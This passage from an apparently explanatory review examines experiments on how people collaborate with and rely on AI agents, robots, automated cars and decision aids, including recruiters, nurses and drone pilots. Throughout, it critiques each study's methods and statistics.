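Experimenters can also keep the description of the partner the same and change how it behaves. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, built five versions of one agent for an online game. Targets cross a circular arena, and a person and an agent each steer an avatar to catch them. Whoever reaches a target first earns up to 15 points, and the aim is a high team score. Markers show which target each player is chasing. The arena holds up to 5 targets at a time in some rounds and up to 15 in others.

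Each of the 287 people in the analysis played three-minute rounds with two of the agents and then chose the one they preferred. They did this once with few targets and once with many. Each percentage is how often people chose that agent over the other one they had played with.

| Agent | How it played | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took the best targets it could, including ones the person was chasing | 20% | 23% |
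| Omit | Avoided targets the person was chasing or would catch on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stayed in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused between catches for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

People scored lowest with the Ignorant agent. They scored highest with the Delay agent when there were few targets, and with the Bottom-Feeder agent when there were many. These higher scores don't show that people played better with those agents, because the game replaced a caught target only at the time it would have left the arena if uncaught. The supply of points was therefore fixed, and any target the agent left alone was still available to the person.

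With few targets, teams scored highest with Ignorant, closely followed by Omit. With many targets, Omit was slightly ahead, but not significantly. Most people preferred Omit to Ignorant, and this preference lowered the team's score little or not at all. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), reports that 82 percent preferred Omit with few targets and 71 percent with many.

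With few targets, 56 percent of participants preferred Bottom-Feeder, an agent that chased low-value targets, to Omit, even though teams with Omit scored higher. With many targets, when chasing low-value ones was plainly wasteful, 84 percent preferred Omit.

### Why the most productive agent was unpopular

Mayer and colleagues conclude that people dislike a large gap between their own score and the agent's, especially when they are behind. In their statistical model, a larger gap made people less likely to choose an agent. "Steals", in which the agent caught a target the person had been chasing, had the same effect, though the evidence for this was convincing only when there were few targets. The scores themselves had no clear effect.

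The model predicted 62 percent of choices from these measures, which is less impressive than it sounds. Ignorant appears in four of the ten possible pairings. Someone who guessed that people would reject Ignorant whenever it appeared, and tossed a coin for the other pairings, would be right with few targets about

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 percent

of the time, if each pairing was equally common. The measures may therefore do little more than identify Ignorant, which had the highest score of any agent, stole the most targets and left people with the fewest points. The experiment can't easily tell which of these people minded.

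The results for Delay suggest that the score gap was not the main reason for people's preferences. The researchers made Delay by adding pauses to Omit to bring the agent's score closer to the person's, yet 77 percent of people preferred Omit to Delay when there were few targets, and 65 percent did when there were many. People may not mind a faster partner as long as it leaves their targets alone.

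People's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80 percent of their choices. This is not very surprising, because someone who has just rated one agent as easier and more fun to play with has come close to stating a preference.

A second experiment, with 93 new people, offered a $2 bonus to those whose team's total score was in the top half. Omit's share of choices rose from 64 to 74 percent and Divide's fell from 59 to 42 percent, while Ignorant remained the least popular. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people's preferences persist despite modest incentives. But the bonus depended on rounds with agents the researchers had assigned, so nobody could earn it by choosing a productive agent. Letting people play a further paid round with the agent they chose would be a better test.

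### Better impressions, same score

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build coloured sequences of cards for a shared score of up to 25, and use a limited supply of tokens to give hints about the colours and numbers of each other's cards. In *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, Osawa, Kawagoe and colleagues (2021) changed the timing of a Hanabi-playing agent without changing how it chose its moves.

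One version of the agent always paused for 3.5 seconds before each move. The other paused for 7.5 seconds before giving a random hint and 9.5 seconds before discarding a random card, which it did when it had no better move. Twenty people played two games with each version. The average scores were 16.1 and 16.3, but people thought the agent with varying pauses worried more (5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

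Only eight of the 20 people noticed that the timing differed. They rated the agent with varying pauses as cleverer (4.9 against 3.8) and friendlier (4.7 against 3.4). The overall averages imply that the other twelve rated it as slightly less clever, at about 4.5 against 4.9. Varying the pauses therefore seems to improve people's opinion of the agent only if they notice the difference.

Fifteen of the same people then compared this agent with one that paused at random, after hearing that only the timing differed. They rated the agent whose pauses fitted its moves as cleverer (5.5 against 4.5) and its intentions as easier to understand (5.4 against 4.3). The game scores were again almost identical.

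The pauses could have helped people play better, because a hint after a long pause was random and a player who realised this would know not to read a suggestion into it. Either people didn't use this information or it helped too little to affect the score. Similarly, artificial waits before a chatbot's answers changed people's opinions but had no detectable effect on their behaviour.

In another experiment, 30 people played with a risk-taking agent and a cautious one. The risk-taking agent would play a card if it had at least a 30 percent chance of fitting a sequence. This threshold rose to 40 percent after one failed play and 60 percent after two, because a third failure ended the game. Average scores were 15.5 with the risk-taking agent and 15.4 with the cautious one.

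Osawa and colleagues expected people to prefer an agent whose attitude to risk matched their own. But people's scores on a risk-taking questionnaire did not significantly predict any of the seven ratings they gave. More optimistic people found the risk-taking agent relatively more predictable, which the researchers take as support for their idea. However, they tested 14 such correlations, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about half the time.

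The two agents' average ratings differed significantly on only one question, about consistency, and the paper gives contradictory accounts of which agent seemed more consistent. It also doesn't report whether people played more boldly with the risk-taking agent, as they did with risk-taking characters in the balloon task.

### When adapting to the agent helps

People may have to adapt to an agent that doesn't adapt to them. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, with 20 people in a simulated kitchen where a person and a helper agent had to cook onion soup and deliver it in a bowl. People could adapt to the helper's plan by taking a bowl from a passing station, or get one from their own dispenser.

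Only two of the six people who adapted finished the task, while all ten who used their own dispenser finished. The paper does not report what the other four did.

People chose whether to adapt, so adapting may not have caused the failures. Those who were already confused may have been more likely to wait for the helper. But ten people finished with their own bowls, so nobody needed the one at the passing station. Adapting could save some effort at best, and it required people to work out what the helper would do.

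When people instead received a fixed plan to follow, everyone finished, in an average of 46 seconds rather than 93. Bhambri and colleagues attribute the difference to people not having to adapt. But the game also highlighted the next suggested action in red, which could have saved time with any partner. A fair comparison would highlight a suggested action in both conditions.

People gain more from adapting to an agent when it supplies something they cannot get alone. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), a person and a simulated robot worked in an office where only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. The robot sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour without asking. Only three people threw such labels away, while the others asked for a different one or changed their plan to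 use the label they had.

Using the wrong label probably did little harm, because people could see what the robot had brought and there was often another document that needed it. In the kitchen, people had to predict what the helper would do before they could benefit from its help.

### How much the robot does without asking

The office study was mainly meant to compare five versions of the robot. Ten of its 50 participants played with each version, so no participant could compare one version with another. Participants earned points by filing documents, shelving books and throwing away rubbish, and someone had to answer the doorbell to receive new deliveries. Each person played three eight-minute rounds.

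| Robot's autonomy | What it did when it saw a reason to change task | Team score | Commands from the person | Rated intelligent (1–5) | Rated helpful (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped, or carried on as before | 206 | 30 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 | 31 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203 | 19 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| High | Changed task and told the person | 211 | 16 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
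| Adaptive | Any of these, depending on the situation | 220 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

When the adaptive robot was confident about the colour, for example, it brought a label without asking, but otherwise it asked the person. The paper concludes that teams performed best with this robot, but none of the differences in score were significant. The adaptive robot's lead over the high-autonomy robot is about one standard error, even when each person's three rounds are treated as independent.

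The ratings were also mixed. People rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, but its lead was significant only over the robot with no autonomy. The moderate robot had the highest average ratings for helpfulness and capability.

Reliance is harder to compare because the robots made different kinds of suggestions. People accepted 66 percent of the moderate robot's suggestions and 42 percent of the adaptive robot's. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they relied less on the adaptive robot, because it did many of the obvious jobs without asking. Its remaining suggestions included doubtful cases and requests for people to change their own plans, which participants often found annoying.

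People may ignore a robot's messages for reasons other than distrust. The low-autonomy robot asked roughly nine questions a minute, and people responded to only 27 percent of them. Some said they had missed the messages because they were concentrating on their own work. Replying also meant moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse.

### Switching control in chess

While the adaptive robot followed rules about when to take the initiative, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, let people decide how to share control in a chess variant called hand-and-brain. Before each move, the player chose a role. As the "brain", they named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI moved one. As the "hand", they made the move after the AI named the type.

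Eight members of a chess club, from novices to advanced players, each played a full game with an AI that played like an intermediate club member. The researchers analysed 381 choices between two roles, and players chose each role almost equally often. Players switched roles on 133 of those turns, or 35 percent, though the paper describes them as rarely switching.

Before a switch, players' gaze was more spread out vertically and less orderly. The position also scored slightly higher on "fragility", a measure of how decisive a moment in the game is. Software that judged facial expressions detected a little more surprise, but the difference was not significant. In interviews, players said they often chose to be the hand when they had many options or were unsure what to do, and the brain when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

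These signals come from very few people. The tests treated all 381 turns as independent, so one player who switched often and looked around a lot could have produced much of the difference in gaze. The researchers excluded one player from their later prediction model because of unreliable gaze data, but that player's turns seem to have remained in the gaze tests.

The model estimated once a second whether the player was about to switch. It was right 64.7 percent of the time using gaze, facial expression and the state of the game, and 60.5 percent without the game data. Always guessing that the player would not switch would have been right on 64.5 percent of turns. That figure isn't directly comparable with the model's scores, because longer turns counted for more in them, and Nargund and colleagues give no suitable baseline. They tested the model on other parts of the same players' games,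 so the results don't show that it would work for new players.

Players made slightly worse moves after switching, by about a tenth of a pawn on average. Switching may not have been the cause, because they tended to switch in more critical positions, where mistakes may be easier to make.

Trust in the AI was low, averaging 2.9 out of 6. The five players who won gave an average rating of 3.5, and the three who drew gave 1.8. Players rated their trust after the game, so winning may have raised it. The choice of role is weak evidence of reliance, because the AI made half of the decision in both roles and even a player who distrusted it completely had to use it.

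### Assigning blame when results come late

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game in which players made up to seven decisions before seeing the final score. Each minute, they decided how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommended a number for defence, and another, OffenseAI, recommended a number for attack. The analysis covers 26 people, who played six games each.

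The most successful approach was to launch defenders late and gradually, but DefenseAI in effect advised sending several at once as soon as enemies arrived. According to Parakh and Feigh, attack timing mattered less, so players who did badly usually had more to gain from changing their defence.

After bad games, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game but kept the same defensive strategy. Players who had favoured attack, or had sent defenders immediately in batches, also changed their overall strategy more after bad games than after good ones. Players became more cautious after heavy losses than after large gains, but the difference was not significant when the researchers included smaller losses and gains.

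Parakh and Feigh interpret the later attacks as a sign that players misplaced the blame, correcting the attack when the defence was at fault. They infer the blame from what players did. After each game they also asked how much players trusted each adviser and whether either had given completely wrong advice, but did not analyse the answers.

A player who knew that the defence had failed might also delay the attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Both jobs used the same five aircraft, and an aircraft could not fly again once its two minutes were up. Parakh and Feigh suggest this explanation themselves, but delaying the attack would have been a weak remedy, even though the player was right about the problem.

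Players may also have been responding to the next game instead of the last one. Easy, medium and hard games came in a fixed order, in which an easier game always followed a hard one and a harder game always followed an easy one. Scores were generally lower in hard games, so a bad result often meant that the next game would be easier. Players could see how many enemies they faced and may have changed their strategy accordingly. The advisers changed too, because the researchers used poorly trained versions in the easy games.

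Another problem is that the coefficients for attack timing convert to round average counts. After bad games, these are 5.5 for early attackers and 1 for late attackers, and after good games they are 2 and 5. Because the figures are so round, the model seems to have compared raw counts of games instead of the share of players who changed. If so, the significant result may partly reflect how many players had attacked early or late initially.

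A clearer test would give players two equally difficult games in a row, with the same advisers. The researchers could then compare what each player changed between games with which adviser that player said had been wrong.

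## Evidence from roads and workplaces

In most of the experiments so far, people who made a mistake lost points or a small bonus. A driver who misjudges an automated car can crash, and a nurse who accepts a wrong prediction can miss an emergency. Studies of drivers and professionals are closer to these situations, though some took place on quiet test roads or used old or artificial cases.

### Following an automated car

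Researchers often use time headway to measure how closely drivers follow the vehicle in front. Time headway is the time a car would take to cover the distance to that vehicle. Two track experiments seem to give conflicting results about what changes it.

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten drivers followed an automated car and a human-driven one at up to 60 km/h. When the automated car looked ordinary, the researchers found no significant difference in how people followed the two. When drivers could recognise it, some followed it more closely ("believers"), some hung back ("sceptics") and others hardly changed ("insensitive" drivers). The researchers conclude that people's responses depend on their trust in the technology, not on how the car drives.

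Ten drivers are too few to support that. The researchers sorted drivers by how they followed, so the group names are an interpretation. They used K-means clustering, which divides any data into as many groups as the researcher asks for. Nobody drives the same way on every run, so chance alone would make some people look like believers and others like sceptics. Retesting the same drivers on another day would show whether they stayed in the same groups.

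Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, did find a difference, and beliefs cannot easily explain it. According to Zhang and Talebpour (2024), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, which reuses the data, the nine drivers did not know what kind of car they were following. The car in front reproduced either a human driver's recorded speeds or the speeds an automated controller would have chosen in the same traffic. The controller's basic rule was

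acceleration = 1.0 × acceleration of the car ahead + 0.58 × speed difference + 0.1 × (gap − desired gap)

with a short delay. The result was generally a smoother drive than the human's.

Rahmati and colleagues conclude that people felt more comfortable behind the automated car, but people may have driven differently only because a car that changes speed smoothly is easier to follow. Similarly, people in the mirror game slowed down with a slower partner. The two track results are compatible, because Zhao's automated car may have driven more like a human, or Zhao's experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

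In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) changed only the car's appearance. The same professional driver drove a Toyota Prius throughout, sometimes with a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. Eighteen men followed it in their own cars for about a kilometre on a quiet public road. Half kept a longer headway when it looked automated and half kept a shorter one, with no significant difference overall. Opposite reactions from drivers who trusted automation and drivers who distrusted it may have cancelled out, but chance would produce a similar split if the car's appearance had no effect.

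### Pulling out in front of a marked car

Soni and colleagues found clearer effects in other manoeuvres. As the Prius approached a junction at 40 km/h, participants waiting there lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out. When the car looked automated, they accepted smaller gaps and left less room in front of it after overtaking.

Before their last three encounters with the "automated" car, about half the participants read that it drove very safely, and the others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. The average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds in the first group and from 6.7 to 6.5 in the second. Only the first group showed a significant drop immediately after reading the description.

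The favourable description may not have caused that drop. By then all the participants had met the car several times without incident, and the group that read the favourable description had started with longer gaps, so it had more room to shorten them. The two groups' gaps did not differ significantly before or after the descriptions. The researchers had also shown participants how to tell the two versions of the car apart, which may have revealed what the experiment was about. Participants were also in no danger at the junction if they lowered a hand too late.

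Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, avoided these problems by observing drivers who did not know they were in a study. In 2019 the researchers drove a Cadillac on Maryland motorways. The car was either unmarked or had "self-driving" signs and a pod on the roof. A person always sat at the wheel, driving manually on half the trips and on the other half using Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

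The percentages below come from the study's counts, combining both ways of driving.

| | Unmarked car | Car marked "self-driving" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who looked at it for over 2 seconds | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Average time taken to pass | 4.4–4.6 s | 5.5–6.0 s |
| Following drivers who tailgated | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Drivers moving in ahead who cut in closely | 11.8% | 13.5% |

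The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Tailgating meant staying less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds, and a close cut-in meant entering the lane with a gap of less than 0.6 seconds. If the 2,123 following drivers count as independent, the signs could plausibly have lowered tailgating by as much as about 2 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 4. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

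The roof sign could also read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". Drivers tailgated less when it read "ON" (10.2 percent) than when it read "OFF" (14.1 percent). Jenness and colleagues take this to suggest that people responded to the words and not just to an odd-looking car. But the unmarked car's rate fell between the two, and a test across all six combinations of sign and driving style found no significant difference. The "ON" and "OFF" comparison was one of many follow-up tests, so the difference may be due to chance.

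Radar measured the tailgating, but an observer in the back seat judged the glances and knew which signs the car was showing. Still, a tenfold difference in long glances is too large for observer bias alone to explain. The novelty of a self-driving car could explain it, since no companies were testing them in the area. People in at least 28 passing vehicles appeared to take photographs or videos, and curiosity may also explain why passing took longer.

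### Recordings of ordinary traffic

Automated cars record the vehicles around them, which gives researchers data on many more drivers, including some who meet such cars often. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 706 cases in Waymo's recordings where a driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 where one cut in ahead of another vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres ahead of the others. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.5 and 9.3 metres.

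They suggest that drivers either exploit the automated car's caution or correctly judge that it will brake smoothly. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1 percent) than ahead of other vehicles (14.4 percent). The drivers cutting in were also typically going faster than the vehicle behind them, by 6.9 km/h with the Waymo car and 3.8 km/h with the others. Most of the gaps were therefore growing. If those typical speeds held, the smaller gap would catch up with the larger one in

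1.99 m ÷ (1.92 − 1.06) m/s ≈ 2.3 seconds

Alhuraish and colleagues describe the higher speed as approaching the automated car faster, but a driver already ahead of it is pulling away.

The distances are also inconsistent. The paper gives the median smallest gap during the manoeuvre as 12.1 metres for the Waymo car, which is larger than the median gap on entry. The two figures therefore cannot both measure the same bumper-to-bumper distance over the same manoeuvre.

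The researchers also acknowledge that the Waymo car leaves more space in front of itself than other drivers do, which may create openings for them to cut in. Jenness and colleagues found no significant rise in close cut-ins when they marked their car, which fits an explanation based on how the Waymo car drives. But Maryland drivers in 2019 had probably never encountered a self-driving car, while some drivers in Waymo's cities may have learned how its cars behave.

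*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers* (Zhang, Masoud and Masoud) used recordings from Lyft's automated cars and found that human drivers kept shorter, less variable headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. Some of the data on following human-driven cars came from a separate dataset recorded on other roads.

The researchers wanted to include only drivers who knew they were following an automated car, but they had no direct evidence of who knew. When a driver's headway changed without a recent change in the automated car's speed, the researchers assumed the driver had just recognised the car as automated, and they discarded the earlier data. If there was no such change, they assumed the driver had known all along. They did not filter the data for drivers following human-driven cars this way. A driver catching up with any car starts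 with a long headway that shrinks and then settles, so discarding the early part only for automated cars could by itself make the headways behind them appear shorter and steadier.

Averages can also shift because drivers end up behind different vehicles. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, a higher share of automated trucks reduced the time people spent at short gaps from 28.5 to 18.1 percent of their following time. This happened because they followed trucks more often and kept longer gaps behind trucks, not because they had become more cautious. Researchers who analysed road recordings without accounting for the type of vehicle in front could mistake this for a response to automation.

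### Recruiters with better and worse AI

At work, people can respond to a more accurate AI by checking it less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against a real score. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, but their decisions did not affect whether anyone was hired.

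Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or perfect recommendations. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on twelve applications, eight of them with the AI, before reviewing the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check. The main comparison, between the 75 and 85 percent AIs, covers 2,592 decisions but only 81 recruiters.

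Recruiters with the better AI followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application and opened fewer of its sections than recruiters with the worse AI. They were also less accurate on average, but the difference was significant on only one of Dell'Acqua's two measures, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary, calls the results clear and striking. The significant difference was not in the share of correct decisions but in a ten-point score that also counted confidence. A correct decision earned 10 points if the recruiter was extremely confident and 6 if they were not confident at all. The recruiters with the worse AI may therefore have been surer of their correct decisions without making many more of them.

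It is also doubtful that recruiters did worse with the better AI because they stopped thinking. That AI was 85 percent accurate, so someone who copied it every time would be right about 85 percent of the time. If recruiters with the worse AI beat those with the better one but were still below 85 percent, those with the better AI must have lost accuracy by overruling good advice. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with both the 85 percent AI and the perfect one, and Dell'Acqua says they were more likely to think independently. This suggests that experienced recruiters, at least, relied on the AI too little.

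The evidence about effort is stronger, because random assignment makes it likely that the AI's accuracy caused the difference in time. But recruiters who took longer were not necessarily more vigilant. A recruiter who judges every application will disagree more often with a worse AI, and disagreements take time to settle. Recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI took longer than those with no AI, while those with perfect recommendations took less time than either group. People in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* were also slower with a less reliable aid, but they were fastest with no aid.

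### When checking less makes decisions worse

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows why a better AI could lower accuracy in principle. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a. If a share p of all candidates are suitable, the chance that this one is suitable is

p s<sup>a−1</sup> / [p s<sup>a−1</sup> + (1 − p)(1 − s)<sup>a−1</sup>]

The recruiter can check the application thoroughly at a cost C, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth. In the model, checking always reveals the truth, so it is worthwhile only if the AI leaves enough doubt, meaning that the chance that the applicant is suitable lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves this much doubt less often, so the recruiter checks fewer applications and misses some errors.

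The size of this effect depends on how burdensome checking is. The figures below are the model's results for AIs that are right 75 and 85 percent of the time (a = 2 and a ≈ 2.74), when half of the candidates are suitable.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications checked when C = 0.1 | 80% | 49% |
| Wrong decisions when C = 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Applications checked when C = 0.3 | 40% | 20% |
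| Wrong decisions when C = 0.3 | 9.0% | 7.1% |

People check less with the better AI in both cases, but their decisions get worse only when checking takes little effort. When checking takes more effort, they skip many checks even with the worse AI, and the better AI's extra accuracy more than makes up for the checks they skip. Real recruiters also make mistakes when they check, which further weakens the case for a less accurate AI.

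### Nurses and misleading predictions

The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was overall, but not which of its recommendations were wrong. The same problem arises in hospitals. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses who each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both the estimate and the notes.

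The researchers measured how well people's ratings separated emergencies from other cases. People did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. If people working alone rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, a 60 percent improvement would raise that difference to 4.8 points. A 100 percent decline would remove it, and a 120 percent decline would reverse it, making people slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

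These figures describe the extremes, so they do not show whether the AI helped overall. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, with effects in the middle of the two ranges, the gains and losses would balance when about 36 percent of predictions were misleading:

60 / (60 + 108) = 0.36

A hospital might reject even a tool that misled people less often than that, because the harm from one missed emergency can outweigh the benefit of several better ratings.

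The AI struggled with some cases that people handled easily alone, and its misleading predictions caused people to make errors even on those cases. Drone operators were also inaccurate after wrong colours, but a concern rating and a choice between two buttons are too different to compare the sizes of the effects. Unlike the drone experiment, the nursing experiment included a condition without AI, so its effect does not simply reflect hard cases. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

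The researchers say that people did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that the errors did not come from laziness or a conscious choice to leave the decision to the AI. But no one can tell from the ratings alone what people were thinking. The participants were mostly students reading records, who could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or return an hour later. Nurses on a ward can do these things, which might help them catch a mistake, but their heavier workload might make them miss more.

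### Watching automation and taking control

People who supervise automated vehicles may have nothing to do for hours, unlike the nurses and recruiters, who judged every case. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. Each pilot described one occasion when they had intervened in automated flight and one when the system had prompted them to act.

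The pilots' reasons for taking control show why doing so is a poor measure of distrust. Three were avoiding bad weather, one was avoiding other aircraft and two were correcting a data-entry mistake. Only three were dealing with a fault in the aircraft, which the system had not yet reported.

Still, some pilots described taking control because they were unsure what the automation would do next. One said that when it unexpectedly held a speed or height, the urge was to take over until the pilot understood what it was doing. Pilots said they trusted the system less when they did not understand it, did not know its current state or did not get a warning they expected. Having seen the system work before, including after a failure, helped them trust it.

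Some pilots could not fly the drone manually, so they had to keep relying on the automation when something went wrong, whether or not they trusted it. Pilots also said that monitoring was tiring and that they could overlook a change if they were looking elsewhere or forgot the earlier reading. Several missed hearing the engine, which had helped them notice problems in crewed aircraft or when standing near the drone.

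These accounts come from memory and don't measure how quickly or how well anyone responded. Grindley and colleagues asked only about events that had not ended badly, and everyone they interviewed had an intervention to describe. The accounts therefore leave out crashes and provide little evidence about pilots who should have stepped in but never noticed the need.

Drivers who use systems such as Super Cruise have a similar job, but the car also monitors them. Jenness and colleagues note that Super Cruise lets drivers look away from the road for only a few seconds. A study of where its users look would therefore measure the effect of that monitoring as well as their trust in the automation. To separate the two, researchers would need to vary how strictly the car enforces attention while keeping its driving the same, and follow the same drivers long enough to see whether their habits change.
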